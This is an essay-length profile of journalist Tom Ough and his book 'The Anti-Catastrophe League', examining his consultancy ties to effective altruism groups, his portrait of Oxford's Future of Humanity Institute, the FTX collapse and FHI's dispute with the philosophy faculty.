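# Tom Ough on effective altruism, longtermism and the people who work on existential risk

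## Who Tom Ough is and how close he stands to the movement

Tom Ough is a British journalist, a senior editor at the online magazine UnHerd and the author of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), a book about people who try to prevent global disasters. Many of those people belong to the effective altruism movement or rely on its money, and many are longtermists. Ough first reported on them in the mid-2010s and has since worked for several organisations connected to them. He knows them much better than most journalists do and has had more reason to like them.

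### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its distinctive habit is to compare options numerically. An effective altruist with £1,000 to give estimates how much illness or death the money would prevent at different charities, then picks the one that would prevent the most, whichever country the beneficiaries live in. Ough defines EA in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), an article for the magazine Asterisk, as "the movement that attempts to quantify altruistic efforts and to maximize them".

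In the book Ough tells the story of EA's beginnings through Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher at Oxford. Ord read the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin a coat to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. He accepted the conclusion, which many readers resist, and looked for the most cost-effective charities in the world. He found that they dealt with neglected diseases in poor countries, and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met a graduate student, Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill), and the two talked about giving for five hours in a graveyard. MacAskill then helped Ord found Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give a tenth of their earnings to causes they judge effective.

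Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument starts from impartiality, the principle that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, however distant they are from us in space, time or kinship. Longtermists take the reasoning of Singer's pond, which is about distance in space, and apply it to time. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, so even slightly improving humanity's chances of survival might be worth more than a large benefit to the present generation. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this case in "Astronomical Waste", a paper that MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves later cited in their own defence of longtermism.

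An existential risk, or X-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a podcast interview, gives both Bostrom's definition and a simpler one from Ord, for whom such risks "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential". Both definitions also cover outcomes other than extinction, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. They exclude a nuclear war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild, though that would still be a global catastrophic risk (GCR), a risk of disaster on a world scale whether or not humanity would survive it. Ough's book covers both kinds of risk.

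These ideas came together at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research institute that Bostrom led from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Ord was one of his early appointments. By Ough's account, EA began with poverty in the developing world and took up the long-run future as technologies such as AI advanced, and Ord's focus changed in the same way. Crary (2023), a critic of the movement writing in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, instead describes the rise of "a conspicuous subset" of effective altruists, many of them affiliated with FHI. By Crary's figures, the money that EA-affiliated groups directed grew during the same period to more than $400 million a year, with pledges in the tens of billions. Crary's description of the change is safer, since plenty of effective altruists still put global health first. But Ough is writing about catastrophe, so he mostly encounters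 the longtermist wing of EA.

### From The Telegraph to catastrophe research

Ough read English at Oxford, according to the podcast London Futurists, and then worked in newspapers, chiefly at The Telegraph, where he was a staff feature-writer and commissioning editor. He left in 2022 after nearly seven years, so he must have joined in about 2015, which is roughly when he first visited FHI. In the book he recalls that "a breathless young newspaper reporter", whom a footnote identifies as Ough himself, visited in the same year as a writer from The New Yorker, whose profile of Bostrom appeared in November 2015. The young reporter compared the place to "the School of Athens taking place in an IT support office". He seems to have knocked on Ord's door unannounced and chatted with him about the deep future of the universe.

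In this joke at his own expense, Ough admits that FHI dazzled him when he was a young, new reporter, and he puts some distance between himself and the person he was then. The Asterisk article of November 2024 describes the keyboards and stray toy-gun pellets in the FHI office but doesn't mention a visiting reporter, so he had either cut the passage or not yet written it.

His publisher, HarperCollins, dates his interest in AI to the same period. On its page for *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, it describes him as one of the first British journalists to cover the dangers of AI, with work from 2016. Publishers write such pages to sell books, and the claim is hard to check, but 2016 was early for a general newspaper reporter, six years before ChatGPT was released.

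Ough's career after 2022 is harder to trace because he did several things at once. According to the notes to a podcast episode, also titled *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, he moved from The Telegraph into research on global catastrophic risks. He also freelanced, writing *Can we make AI safe?* for the magazine Prospect just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The article is a profile of Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The Asterisk article followed a year later, and he expanded it into the book's chapter on FHI. By the summer of 2025 he was at UnHerd, where his author page lists articles from May of that year on, and he was co-hosting Anglofuturism, a podcast about a technologically ambitious future for Britain.

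### The organisations he has worked for

HarperCollins also describes Ough as "embedded" in the field of existential risk, and adds that he has worked for an organisation that gives advice on philanthropy and aims to pay for the best answers to the gravest problems. It leaves the organisation unnamed. The magazine Works in Progress, in its author note *Tom Ough*, is more forthcoming and lists him as a consultant for four bodies:

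- **Effective Giving** advises wealthy donors on where their money will do the most good.
- **Longview** (Longview Philanthropy in full) does similar work for large donors, with a strong interest in threats to future generations, such as AI and engineered pandemics.
- **ARIA**, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body that funds ambitious, high-risk research. It is not an EA organisation.
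- **The Swift Centre** (Works in Progress spells it "Center") is a nonprofit that publishes forecasts by expert forecasters and people from the financial industry.

Either of the first two could be the unnamed organisation on the publisher's page. Both are firmly part of EA, and both exist to direct money to the kind of work Ough writes about. The Swift Centre is also close to EA. *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, records plans for forecasts on longtermist topics and, as of July 2022, $2 million from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

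Works in Progress doesn't give dates, hours or fees for any of these jobs. ARIA opened in January 2023, so at least that consultancy must have come after he left The Telegraph. It is unknown whether he worked for the Swift Centre while it was spending FTX money.

According to his biography on We Can Be Weirdos, a podcast on which he was a guest, Ough has also done research for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank concerned with innovation policy, and for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The work for Blueprint matters more here because Ough's chapter on engineered pandemics discusses far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms, though real-world evidence on its safety and efficacy is still thin. Blueprint spent two years on a 266-page report about far-UVC, according to *Exploring Far-UVC*, a post on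 the EA Forum. Ough may well have formed his good opinion of the technology on the merits, but readers of that chapter would want to know that he had done research for one of far-UVC's main promoters.

### What he has disclosed

Ough does not mention any of these consultancies in the FHI chapter or in the Asterisk article it grew from. Asterisk's author line calls him "a journalist and researcher" who is writing a book. Prospect lists him as "a freelance journalist" and UnHerd as a senior editor, and the Hobbhahn profile carries no note about outside work. He has hardly hidden the ties, since Works in Progress prints four of them beneath his name and his publisher uses his involvement as a selling point. But a reader of the FHI story would have to look them up elsewhere.

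People can easily misjudge how close Ough stands to the movement, as an exchange from August 2025 shows. He spent an evening answering written questions from effective altruists on the EA Forum, in a session published as *AMA* ("ask me anything") (Tremlett and Ough, 2025). Oscar Sykes asked him, "as somewhat of an outsider", what the AI safety community gets wrong. Ough didn't comment on that description, but his answer mentioned "my friends at the Meaning Alignment Institute", a research group that works on AI and human values. Sykes also asked how he had become interested in EA, but Ough skipped that half of the question and answered what he called "the more interesting conceptual" half.

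There is some case for calling Ough an outsider, though. Throughout the session he talks about effective altruists as other people. He doubts that it will be "very useful for me to speculate on EA's behalf", and says he is better placed to advise young journalists than young EAs. He never calls himself a member in his answers. He is probably a friendly contractor and chronicler of the movement who has never committed to its beliefs.

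### Journalism, activism and embedding

Sykes also asked Ough whether he hoped to achieve something with the book. Ough said he would call it "a work of journalism rather than activism", apart from a few unguarded remarks on the stupidity of not building more nuclear power stations. He said he therefore had no particular goals in mind, though he would certainly like to live in a world safe from global catastrophic risks. Consistent with this, he told aspiring reporters in the same session that editors want original reporting and untold stories, and that an interesting topic is not enough.

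It is a fair description of how he works. He based the FHI chapter on interviews and asked the other side for comment. But a writer can report honestly, with no campaign in mind, and still pick up the assumptions of the people he spends time with. His publisher's word "embedded" comes from war reporting, for a journalist who lives and travels with a military unit. Such a reporter sees things that nobody at a press conference will see, but he also relies on the soldiers for protection and usually ends up fond of them.

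Ough has had good access to the people he writes about. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior FHI researcher who resigned in 2021, showed Ough his resignation letter when asked, and Bostrom talked to Ough at length. For a later chapter, Ough drew on insiders at 10 Downing Street and the UK AI Security Institute. He also understands the ideas, unlike some journalists who have written about longtermism.

Ough's closeness to the movement also has drawbacks, at least in who talked to him. In the FHI chapter he names and quotes ten people he interviewed, nine of whom had worked at FHI. Chris Timpson, who chaired the Oxford philosophy faculty with which FHI was at odds, declined to comment, and the university answered a detailed set of questions by reissuing a vague statement. Ough tells his readers about both refusals, and one of the nine insiders is a severe critic, but most of his material on the quarrel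 still comes from FHI's side. Bostrom, the chapter's main subject, now hosts it on his personal website with Ough's permission, so he evidently didn't feel unfairly treated.

Financial dependence is a separate concern from sympathy. A freelance who consults for Longview or Effective Giving may hope for another contract, and the people he profiles may be seeking grants from the same donors. Nothing in Ough's published work shows that this affected what he wrote, but it is a reason to give extra weight to his criticisms, which went against his own interests, and to treat his praise with slightly more care.

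### Three kinds of evidence for his view

Ough has never published an overall judgment of EA, so his opinion has to be inferred from three kinds of material, which are not equally good evidence.

The best evidence of how close Ough stands to the movement is what he says in his own voice. In the FHI chapter, he writes that Bostrom and his team are "widely and deservedly credited" with making the study of existential risk a serious academic pursuit, and "deservedly" is his own judgment rather than a report of other people's opinion. His answers on the EA Forum are also evidence, though he was a guest with a new book to promote and had good reason to be polite.

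Ough also reports other people's views. Asked how British journalists see EA, he mentioned a school of thought on which longtermists are "a bunch of sci-fi fantasists doing the bidding of Big Tech". He called that school contrarian, and it would be a mistake to attribute its opinion to him. It would also be a mistake to attribute to him the praise of a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, who told him that EA was among the biggest successes of applied philosophy in a century. Such quotations are evidence of what he thought worth printing, but only weak evidence of what he believes.

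His choice of subjects is the weakest evidence that he is close to the movement. Four of the ten pieces that Prospect displays under his name are about AI or extreme risks, and another is about protecting children from lead paint, a cause popular with effective altruists who work on global health. But the list also includes an interview with a psychologist on how to train your boyfriend. The book has chapters on FHI and on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, but it also covers asteroids, solar storms and ageing, and gives a chapter to geothermal power, a personal enthusiasm that has little to do with EA. Anybody writing about the prevention of catastrophe would have to meet a lot of effective altruists, since they fund and staff so much of it. Choosing them as subjects shows that he finds them interesting and important, but he could think that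 of people who alarmed him.

In practice the first two sorts can be hard to tell apart, because Ough tends to shift into his subjects' point of view without signalling it. He ends the FHI chapter by explaining that Bostrom may write no more books, as they take years and Bostrom thinks shorter projects suit the present moment better. The last line is "AGI is coming, and time is short." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people in all areas.) This could be a paraphrase of Bostrom's reason or Ough's own belief. He closed the Asterisk article with the same words, and they are just as ambiguous there.

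## The people he admires, and how he uses their eccentricity

### The anti-catastrophe league

The anti-catastrophe league is a name Ough made up for everybody in his book, many of whom have little to do with one another. He first wanted to call the book "The Doom Busters", after the war film *The Dam Busters*, but his agent talked him into a title that didn't depend on knowing 1950s cinema. Both titles present scattered specialists as a team of heroes, and others took up the idea. The hosts of London Futurists billed his subjects as "real-life superheroes". In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, a mixed review for The Spectator, Poole (2025) called the league the book's "conceit" and pictured its members as "superhero boffins".

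Ough summarised the book chapter by chapter for effective altruists in August 2025, and the people in it are a very mixed group. He opens with Andy Weber, an American diplomat who tracked down nuclear weapons material that post-Soviet Russia had lost control of. On a rough count, seven of the fourteen chapters have little to do with EA: those on asteroids, solar storms, nuclear weapons, climate change, geothermal power, bioweapons diplomacy and ageing. Four centre on people from EA or from the AI safety community that developed alongside it. They cover FHI, AI alignment, the whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo, and ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed the world if something blocks out the sun. The other three combine people from inside and outside these communities. Anders Sandberg of FHI, for instance, discusses tampering with supervolcanoes before they erupt in the chapter on that subject.

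The longtermists at FHI benefit from appearing between the geothermal drillers and the pandemic specialists. NASA's engineers changed the course of an asteroid in 2022 and measured the change, and Weber found the missing material, but nobody can check in the same way whether a philosophy paper about extinction made extinction less likely. The arrangement also makes EA look smaller and more ordinary. Readers who know the movement only through Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, see it here as one of several groups working on disasters.

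The comparison can also work against the longtermists. Poole, who enjoyed the asteroid mission and liked the drilling chapter best, called asteroids, volcanoes and solar storms "much more dangerous in the real world" than AI.

Ough signals that some members of the league have a stronger case than others. In his summary, he calls solar storms "a disputed GCR" and John Kappenman, who warns about them, "a doubted prophet of doom". He says only that FHI pondered "more speculative risks".

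### FHI as Ough tells it

*The Misfit Prodigy*, the chapter on FHI in Ough (2025), opens with the institute's closure and then goes back to 1989, when Bostrom, a Swedish teenager, was reading German philosophy in a forest clearing. He came away with a passion for learning, left school to study at home and later took degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In his spare time he fell in with transhumanists, who hope to use technology to improve human bodies and radically lengthen human lives. By 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, where he cultivated James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who lived on a private island in Bermuda. According to FHI legend, the university seated the two men together at a dinner for donors. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for FHI, enough to support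 a few people for three years.

Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially" and for people willing to work on problems that had no settled method. He excused them from teaching and, eventually, from most of the pressure to publish in journals. Ough calls this protection a "carapace". With that protection, according to Sandberg's history of the institute, FHI would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract clever people to it and then move on. The first topic was the ethics of human enhancement. In the early 2010s Bostrom and others turned to AI, and one chapter of a book he was writing on catastrophic risks grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised.

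Ough also credits FHI's researchers with practical work. Owain Evans and two research scholars produced a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, which major developers still use. Katja Grace, with Evans and others, began a project that surveys experts on where AI is heading. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Ough says they did this "after a period at FHI" but doesn't say what they learned there, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to FHI.

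His broadest praise is for the movements around the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Besides saying that Bostrom's team is "deservedly credited" with making existential risk a serious study, he writes that EA and longtermism "have been responsible for a colossal amount of work and funding" for pandemic prevention, AI safety research and similar causes. This reads as a tribute because Ough puts it in a passage about FHI's "offspring", straight after the institute's funeral. The word "colossal" describes only size, and a hostile writer could have used it too. He allows that FHI may have been the movements' midwife rather than their parent. FHI's memorial website similarly lists both among the ideas that the institute helped to germinate.

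### The world without FHI

Ough then asks what would have happened if FHI had never existed. An effective altruist would judge the institute this way, crediting it only with the difference between a world that has it and a world that lacks it. Ough concedes that people would still have invented AI governance and eventually asked whether digital minds can feel. But he thinks the world would be "even shorter of talent and expertise", and that people would have recognised the threats from rogue and misused AI later.

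This modest claim is probably correct. Dozens of FHI's former staff now work in AI companies, think tanks and government, and the Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute. But Ough doesn't estimate how much later the world would have recognised the danger without FHI, and his own chapter gives a reason to think somebody would have warned of it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI with no university affiliation, was already frightened of the technology. Ough treats Yudkowsky's joint paper with Bostrom as the moment when these ideas entered academia, which implies that much of what FHI added was Oxford's respectability.

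It is harder to say whether drawing the world's attention to advanced AI was good. Ough himself points out that Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, admired *Superintelligence*, and that men like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If FHI spurred on the people building AI as much as the people worried about it, it gave nobody extra time to prepare. Ough leaves the question open, citing Bostrom's remark that it is too early to tell, as with the French Revolution.

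### Mice, whiteboards and cabbage

FHI's old office had a central room with whiteboards round much of its wall, which staff called the "whiteboard panopticon". Ough lists some of what they worked out there: possible solutions to AI safety, a prediction of how an interstellar war would go, and Sandberg's thoughts on what music would be like if time had more than one dimension. One researcher was briefly overjoyed because he wrongly believed he had solved AI safety. Ough makes this funny by putting it all in one sentence, but by 2025 governments and companies were paying people to work on AI safety. The list also suggests why FHI got to AI early, since its staff were prepared to think about practically anything.

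Ough uses Bostrom's smoothie differently, to make him briefly approachable before showing how his colleagues regarded him. Bostrom would arrive in the afternoon, make himself a vegetable drink that he wryly called his "elixir", and work into the small hours. The ingredients included cabbage, cauliflower, carrot, lime and olive oil. Right after this, Ough quotes Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI. In five years she knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times, and she would find him so still in thought that, she said, a bomb could have gone off without his noticing.

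Ough writes most fondly about the house that Bostrom and Sandberg shared in FHI's early days with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of modern times. Parfit slept in what Sandberg called "a little cubby hole" while Bostrom had the master bedroom. A mouse ate their food and evaded their ethical traps until Sandberg accidentally killed it while throwing out some rubbish. He buried it behind the Ashmolean Museum. Ough notes later in the chapter that longtermism owes a lot to Parfit, but he never explains what Parfit argued, so a newcomer will remember these stories better than the philosophy.

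Ough hardly jokes about Toby Ord. By most people's standards, Ord's pledge is much odder than drinking cabbage, but Ough presents it as simply consistent with Singer's argument. He also quotes Fin Moorhouse, a young researcher who worked alongside Ord for two years and considers him morally "the real deal", and does nothing to undercut that judgment.

Ough uses his subjects' eccentricity deliberately, and he has more or less described the method. When an effective altruist asked him in August 2025 for tips on writing about the movement's ideas, he said that people like to take in information through stories, such as "stories about unusual people whose place in the world is at stake". He found EA writing rather "prolix and abstract" for a general audience. He advised telling the story as you would in the pub, keeping only what people find interesting, especially when the topic is unfamiliar.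 The FHI chapter follows this advice closely, with a cast of unusual people and a university that is losing patience with them.

Ough never uses an odd habit as a reason to doubt an idea in this chapter, which suggests that he isn't mocking the people he describes. The doubts come from critics' arguments or from his own thoughts about Altman. He also jokes about himself. When he mentions the Huel in FHI's fridge, a meal-replacement drink, he adds in a footnote that a newspaper once forced him to live on it for five days. The comic details mostly make strange ideas approachable, though sometimes, as with Parfit, they take the place of an explanation.

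### What he added for the book

Ough added much of the comedy when he expanded the Asterisk article into the chapter. The mouse, the olive oil and the foam swords with which Bostrom and his future wife once duelled in the street appear only in the chapter. Ough cut a mention of Sandberg's paper on what would happen if the Earth turned into a pile of blueberries. He also cut the names of several concepts that FHI helped to develop, which were more useful. They included information hazards (true information that could do harm if it spread) and the unilateralist's curse (when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most over-optimistic of them may take it for everybody). Both would have shown a general reader what FHI's thinking produced.

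His strongest judgments are new as well. The article credits FHI with "foundational work on AI safety", but "deservedly" and "colossal" appear only in the book, as does the passage about a world without the institute. So does the story of Ord and the drowning child. Asterisk's readers get only a one-line definition of EA, while the book's readers get a moral argument and a man who acted on it, which makes the movement much easier to like. (Many of Asterisk's readers would have known the argument already.)

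But Ough also made the chapter more critical. He added two outside assessments of FHI's ideas, one of them severe, and the comparison with the French Revolution. He wrote in the article that FHI was "a bureaucratic sinner" in the university's eyes, but in the book he makes that judgement himself. He seems to have become more willing to state his own views, both favourable and critical.

In a comparison that he moved from a footnote into the main text, Ough observes that another Oxford institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and calls it "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible". GPI used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good, and published widely in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison was soon out of date, because Ough's book came out on 17 July 2025 and GPI, by its own account, closed at the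 end of that month. Its statement gives no reason, so it would be rash to blame the faculty again. But GPI lasted seven years and FHI nineteen, which weakens any suggestion that FHI closed because it was zany.

### Is he too kind?

Poole complains that the book gives "too many chapters" to "doomers", people who expect AI to kill everyone, and writes that their beliefs are probably "just another millennarian apocalypse cult". He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or how one would behave, and that putting a probability on the catastrophe is like "blindfold darts". He adds that nobody in the book seems bothered by the harm AI already does to students, courts and artists.

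The word "cult" adds little to the argument here. Many sects have wrongly predicted the end of the world, but that doesn't show whether a forecast about a particular technology is sound. If nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave, that is hardly a reason to relax. Poole's criticism is stronger on present-day harms. Ough leaves these out of the FHI chapter, although he has told effective altruists that he worries about recommender algorithms.

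The Spectator Australia's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), a longer version of the same review, criticises Ough's own reasoning. Ough treats huge natural disasters as a fairly remote worry because they happen so rarely. The review calls this irrational, since one could happen tomorrow. That is true, but an event that happens on average once in 10,000 years has only about a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given century, and one that happens on average once in 100 million years has about a one in a million chance. The objection would succeed only if Ough thought that disasters happened at regular intervals.

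Goodreads users have been kinder to the book than to the people in it. Of the 24 who rated it, 15 gave it four or five stars, but one reader disliked its "egotistical brainiacs" and another, W.S. Luk, was "sometimes skeptical" of those profiled. A third began skimming at the FHI chapter, which seemed to be mostly about office politics, and asked how seriously to take big thinkers who couldn't hire a competent office manager. Bad administration doesn't make an institute wrong about extinction, but the complaint shows the risk in Ough's pub method, because this reader remembered the quarrel with Oxford and wanted more about the work. Yates Buckley made the more serious criticism, that Ough doesn't explore the ethical paradoxes of existential risk in depth. That is true of the FHI chapter. Ough reports Bostrom's argument that delay wastes astronomical numbers of possible lives, and he enjoys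 the prose, but he never asks whether people who may never exist should count for so much.

The newspaper praise on the publisher's page for Ough's book adds little. The Times called the book "Consummate and thorough", which doesn't show what its reviewer thought of longtermists. The Spectator called it "Darkly entertaining". Poole used a similar phrase, "entertainingly dark", when thanking Ough for a book that left him more worried about volcanoes.

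The best defence of Ough's tone comes from Gavin Leech, a researcher who knows this world well. Leech called Ough's book "uniquely unburdened" in a Goodreads review. He thought other recent discussions of X-risk were politicised, haunted, or full of gossip about whom Bankman-Fried had liked. Ough, "a cheerful embedded observer", had no reason to feel slighted by any of that and could offer a fresh look "without baggage". Leech says Ough is a friend, so the warmth needs discounting. His description is still accurate, and it fits the sceptics' complaints, since a writer with no grudges is good company and describes people well but is less likely to press them on their philosophy.

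The people he described seem happy enough with his portrayal. Bostrom hosts the chapter, and the Future of Humanity Institute's website links to both the chapter and the Asterisk article. The linked material includes the opinion of Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, that a good part of the institute's research was of low quality.

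## What worries him: the FTX collapse, scandal and poor management

### Effective altruism's billionaire

The collapse of FTX probably did more harm to effective altruism's reputation than anything else, and Ough gives it little more than a paragraph. He assumes readers know roughly how Sam Bankman-Fried became one of the movement's biggest donors.

MacAskill told that story in Clearer Thinking's 2024 podcast episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* In 2012 he met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, and they discussed "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and gave money to EA organisations. He later helped set up Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and FTX, an exchange where others could trade it. By the end of 2021 FTX was valued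 at $40 billion, and he was promising to give away nearly everything he owned.

Much of this money was to go through the Future Fund, the branch of FTX's charitable foundation that dealt with existential risk. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid, part-time adviser. Bankman-Fried talked of giving about $100 million in the first year and billions later. Crary reports in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview. Works in Progress later listed Ough as a consultant to Longview. He hasn't said when he worked for it, the fund may not have paid Longview what it committed, and nothing suggests that any of FTX's money reached him.

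Unlike a bank, an exchange should keep its customers' deposits rather than lend them out. In late 2022 a leaked balance sheet from Alameda frightened FTX's customers, who tried to withdraw their money and found that FTX couldn't pay. FTX declared bankruptcy that November. Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues pleaded guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted him a year later. *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and 25-year prison sentence in June 2026. He had applied for a presidential pardon that same week (*Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, ABC News, 2026).

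### "A single, delirious summer"

Ough introduces Bankman-Fried at the point in the chapter when FHI is losing staff. Tanya Singh had left in June 2022, and by then the institute had shrunk to its size of five years earlier. Ough supposes that a billionaire effective altruist must have looked like very good news. He describes "a single, delirious summer" in which half the people in Trajan House, the office FHI shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, seemed to be travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried's circle was preparing "a barrage of longtermist philanthropy". Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, remembered a buoyant mood. Ord was "apparently" one of the few reluctant to get involved. Then Bankman-Fried's empire collapsed, it emerged that he had swindled millions of people, and his deceit "had tarred his allies".

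In this account Bankman-Fried does the deceiving, and EA and FHI are merely tainted by it. Ough does criticise them a little. His own word "delirious" implies poor judgement, and Ord's reluctance implies that the others could have hesitated too. But "apparently" marks Ord's reluctance as hearsay, and Ough doesn't say what worried Ord or why so few people shared the worry.

Ough also dates the collapse to October 2022, a month early, and calls Bankman-Fried the world's youngest billionaire. MacAskill more plausibly remembers him as the richest self-made billionaire under 30. Both errors were already in Ough's November 2024 article. They don't change the story, but they suggest that he saw FTX only as background, another setback for an institute that was already failing.

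Ough's omissions matter more. He never names the Future Fund, and he mentions MacAskill several times without saying that MacAskill advised it. He also doesn't mention that Beckstead, who ran the fund, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI lists a 2015 paper by Beckstead among its key publications. It was therefore closer to the affair than the word "tarred" implies, though this doesn't mean that anybody there knew about the fraud.

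### Warnings and ideas

Ough doesn't discuss whether EA's leaders should have foreseen the collapse. Crary says effective altruists raised alarms about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the bankruptcy, and cites a press report that one EA group debated his ethics in 2018. MacAskill's account partly supports this. Early in Alameda's history, several staff told Bankman-Fried the company would collapse under him, and then left. They called him reckless and said he had no interest in management. MacAskill mostly heard their side, took no position, and now thinks the episode foreshadowed what came later.

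In his defence, MacAskill points out that some of the people who had left later changed their minds, or seemed to. They traded on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there. Leading venture capital firms had invested in it. In September 2022 MacAskill heard that FTX was trying to raise money in the Middle East and asked Nishad Singh, its head of engineering, whether anything was wrong. Singh said no, and later pleaded guilty to fraud. MacAskill has an obvious interest in telling it this way, but his account is believable, because recklessness doesn't imply fraud and professional investors missed the fraud too.

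But the early warnings did give EA's leaders a reason not to hold Bankman-Fried up as an example, and MacAskill held him up as one on podcasts. He says he now assumes effective altruists are no more honest than other people, and that he trusts proper oversight more than good character. As far as he knows, FTX had no board.

Ough also doesn't ask whether the movement's ideas contributed. EA borrows heavily from utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. People who reason this way often compare gambles by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Suppose a bet has a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything good in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it all. The expected value is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times what exists now, so a strict maximiser would accept. After ten such bets in a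 row, the chance that the world survives is about 1 in 840. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, recalled an interview in which Bankman-Fried said more or less that he would bet the whole world for a slight gain in expected value.

MacAskill had wondered whether the trial would reveal a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud. He has since concluded that Bankman-Fried never made such a calculation, because the fraud was a terrible bet even by utilitarian standards. He also cites Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, who found that white-collar criminals often act without much thought. MacAskill admits that the ideas may have had an indirect influence. Bankman-Fried may have excused some of his own behavior because he believed he was doing enormous good, and he may have paid too little attention to what could go wrong. The second seems likely, given how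 he talked about risk.

Crary calls the fraud "a sideshow to the main event". Crary argues that longtermism attracts rich donors because its advocates never question the economic system that made those donors rich. They tell donors that they can save the world, divert attention from people who are suffering now, and give private foundations power over public life without making them answer to voters. These criticisms would apply even if every donor obeyed the law. Most of the argument applies to any large foundation, as Crary accepts, so it can't explain why this particular donor stole. But it helps explain why people who were about to receive billions asked so little about where the money came from.

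Ough discusses none of this. The closest he comes is an aside in the book that EA's "uncompromising utilitarianism" has been known to annoy people. He offers this as a possible reason for Oxford's coolness towards the movement and doesn't connect it with FTX.

### How journalists see effective altruism

In August 2025 an effective altruist asked Ough how British journalists perceive the movement. He thought most probably still didn't know what it was, and some would "think immediately of SBF". He knew of contrarians who see longtermists as servants of Big Tech, and of others who were well disposed towards effective altruists without sharing their worldview. This was a guess, but a plausible one from someone with friends in both camps. If Bankman-Fried is the first person a sceptical journalist thinks of, a fuller account of him would have been useful in a book for general readers.

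Ough is particularly irritated by The Guardian, whose headline when FHI closed described Bostrom as an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". He complains that the paper made the most of a single donation in order to invoke "its favourite folk devil", and then retold EA's scandals. The complaint isn't in the Asterisk article, so he added it for the book.

He is right about Musk. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg, 2024), records that its researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that distributed Musk's money. Open Philanthropy gave FHI nearly £15 million in 2017 and 2018. His objection about the scandals is weaker, since he retells two of them himself, FTX briefly and Bostrom's old email at some length. He seems to dislike a paper using them to sum up FHI.

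### The quarrel with Oxford

Ough says much more about FHI's quarrel with the Faculty of Philosophy, and he is more willing to blame the institute here. Well before he reaches the quarrel, he warns the reader of "its staff's mistakes – historic and ongoing".

In late 2020 the university froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, which the institute's staff believed was meant to throttle their work. Sandberg writes of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and says that much of Open Philanthropy's larger grant, then the biggest in the faculty's history, was never spent. FHI's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. Ough's most serious example concerns Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid and was offered money to extend it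 worldwide. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

FHI gave offence too, mostly in small ways. Its staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. In the magazine version, Ough tells how they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills. They also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more independence, which was badly received. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough agrees that FHI was at fault but calls its misdeeds minor.

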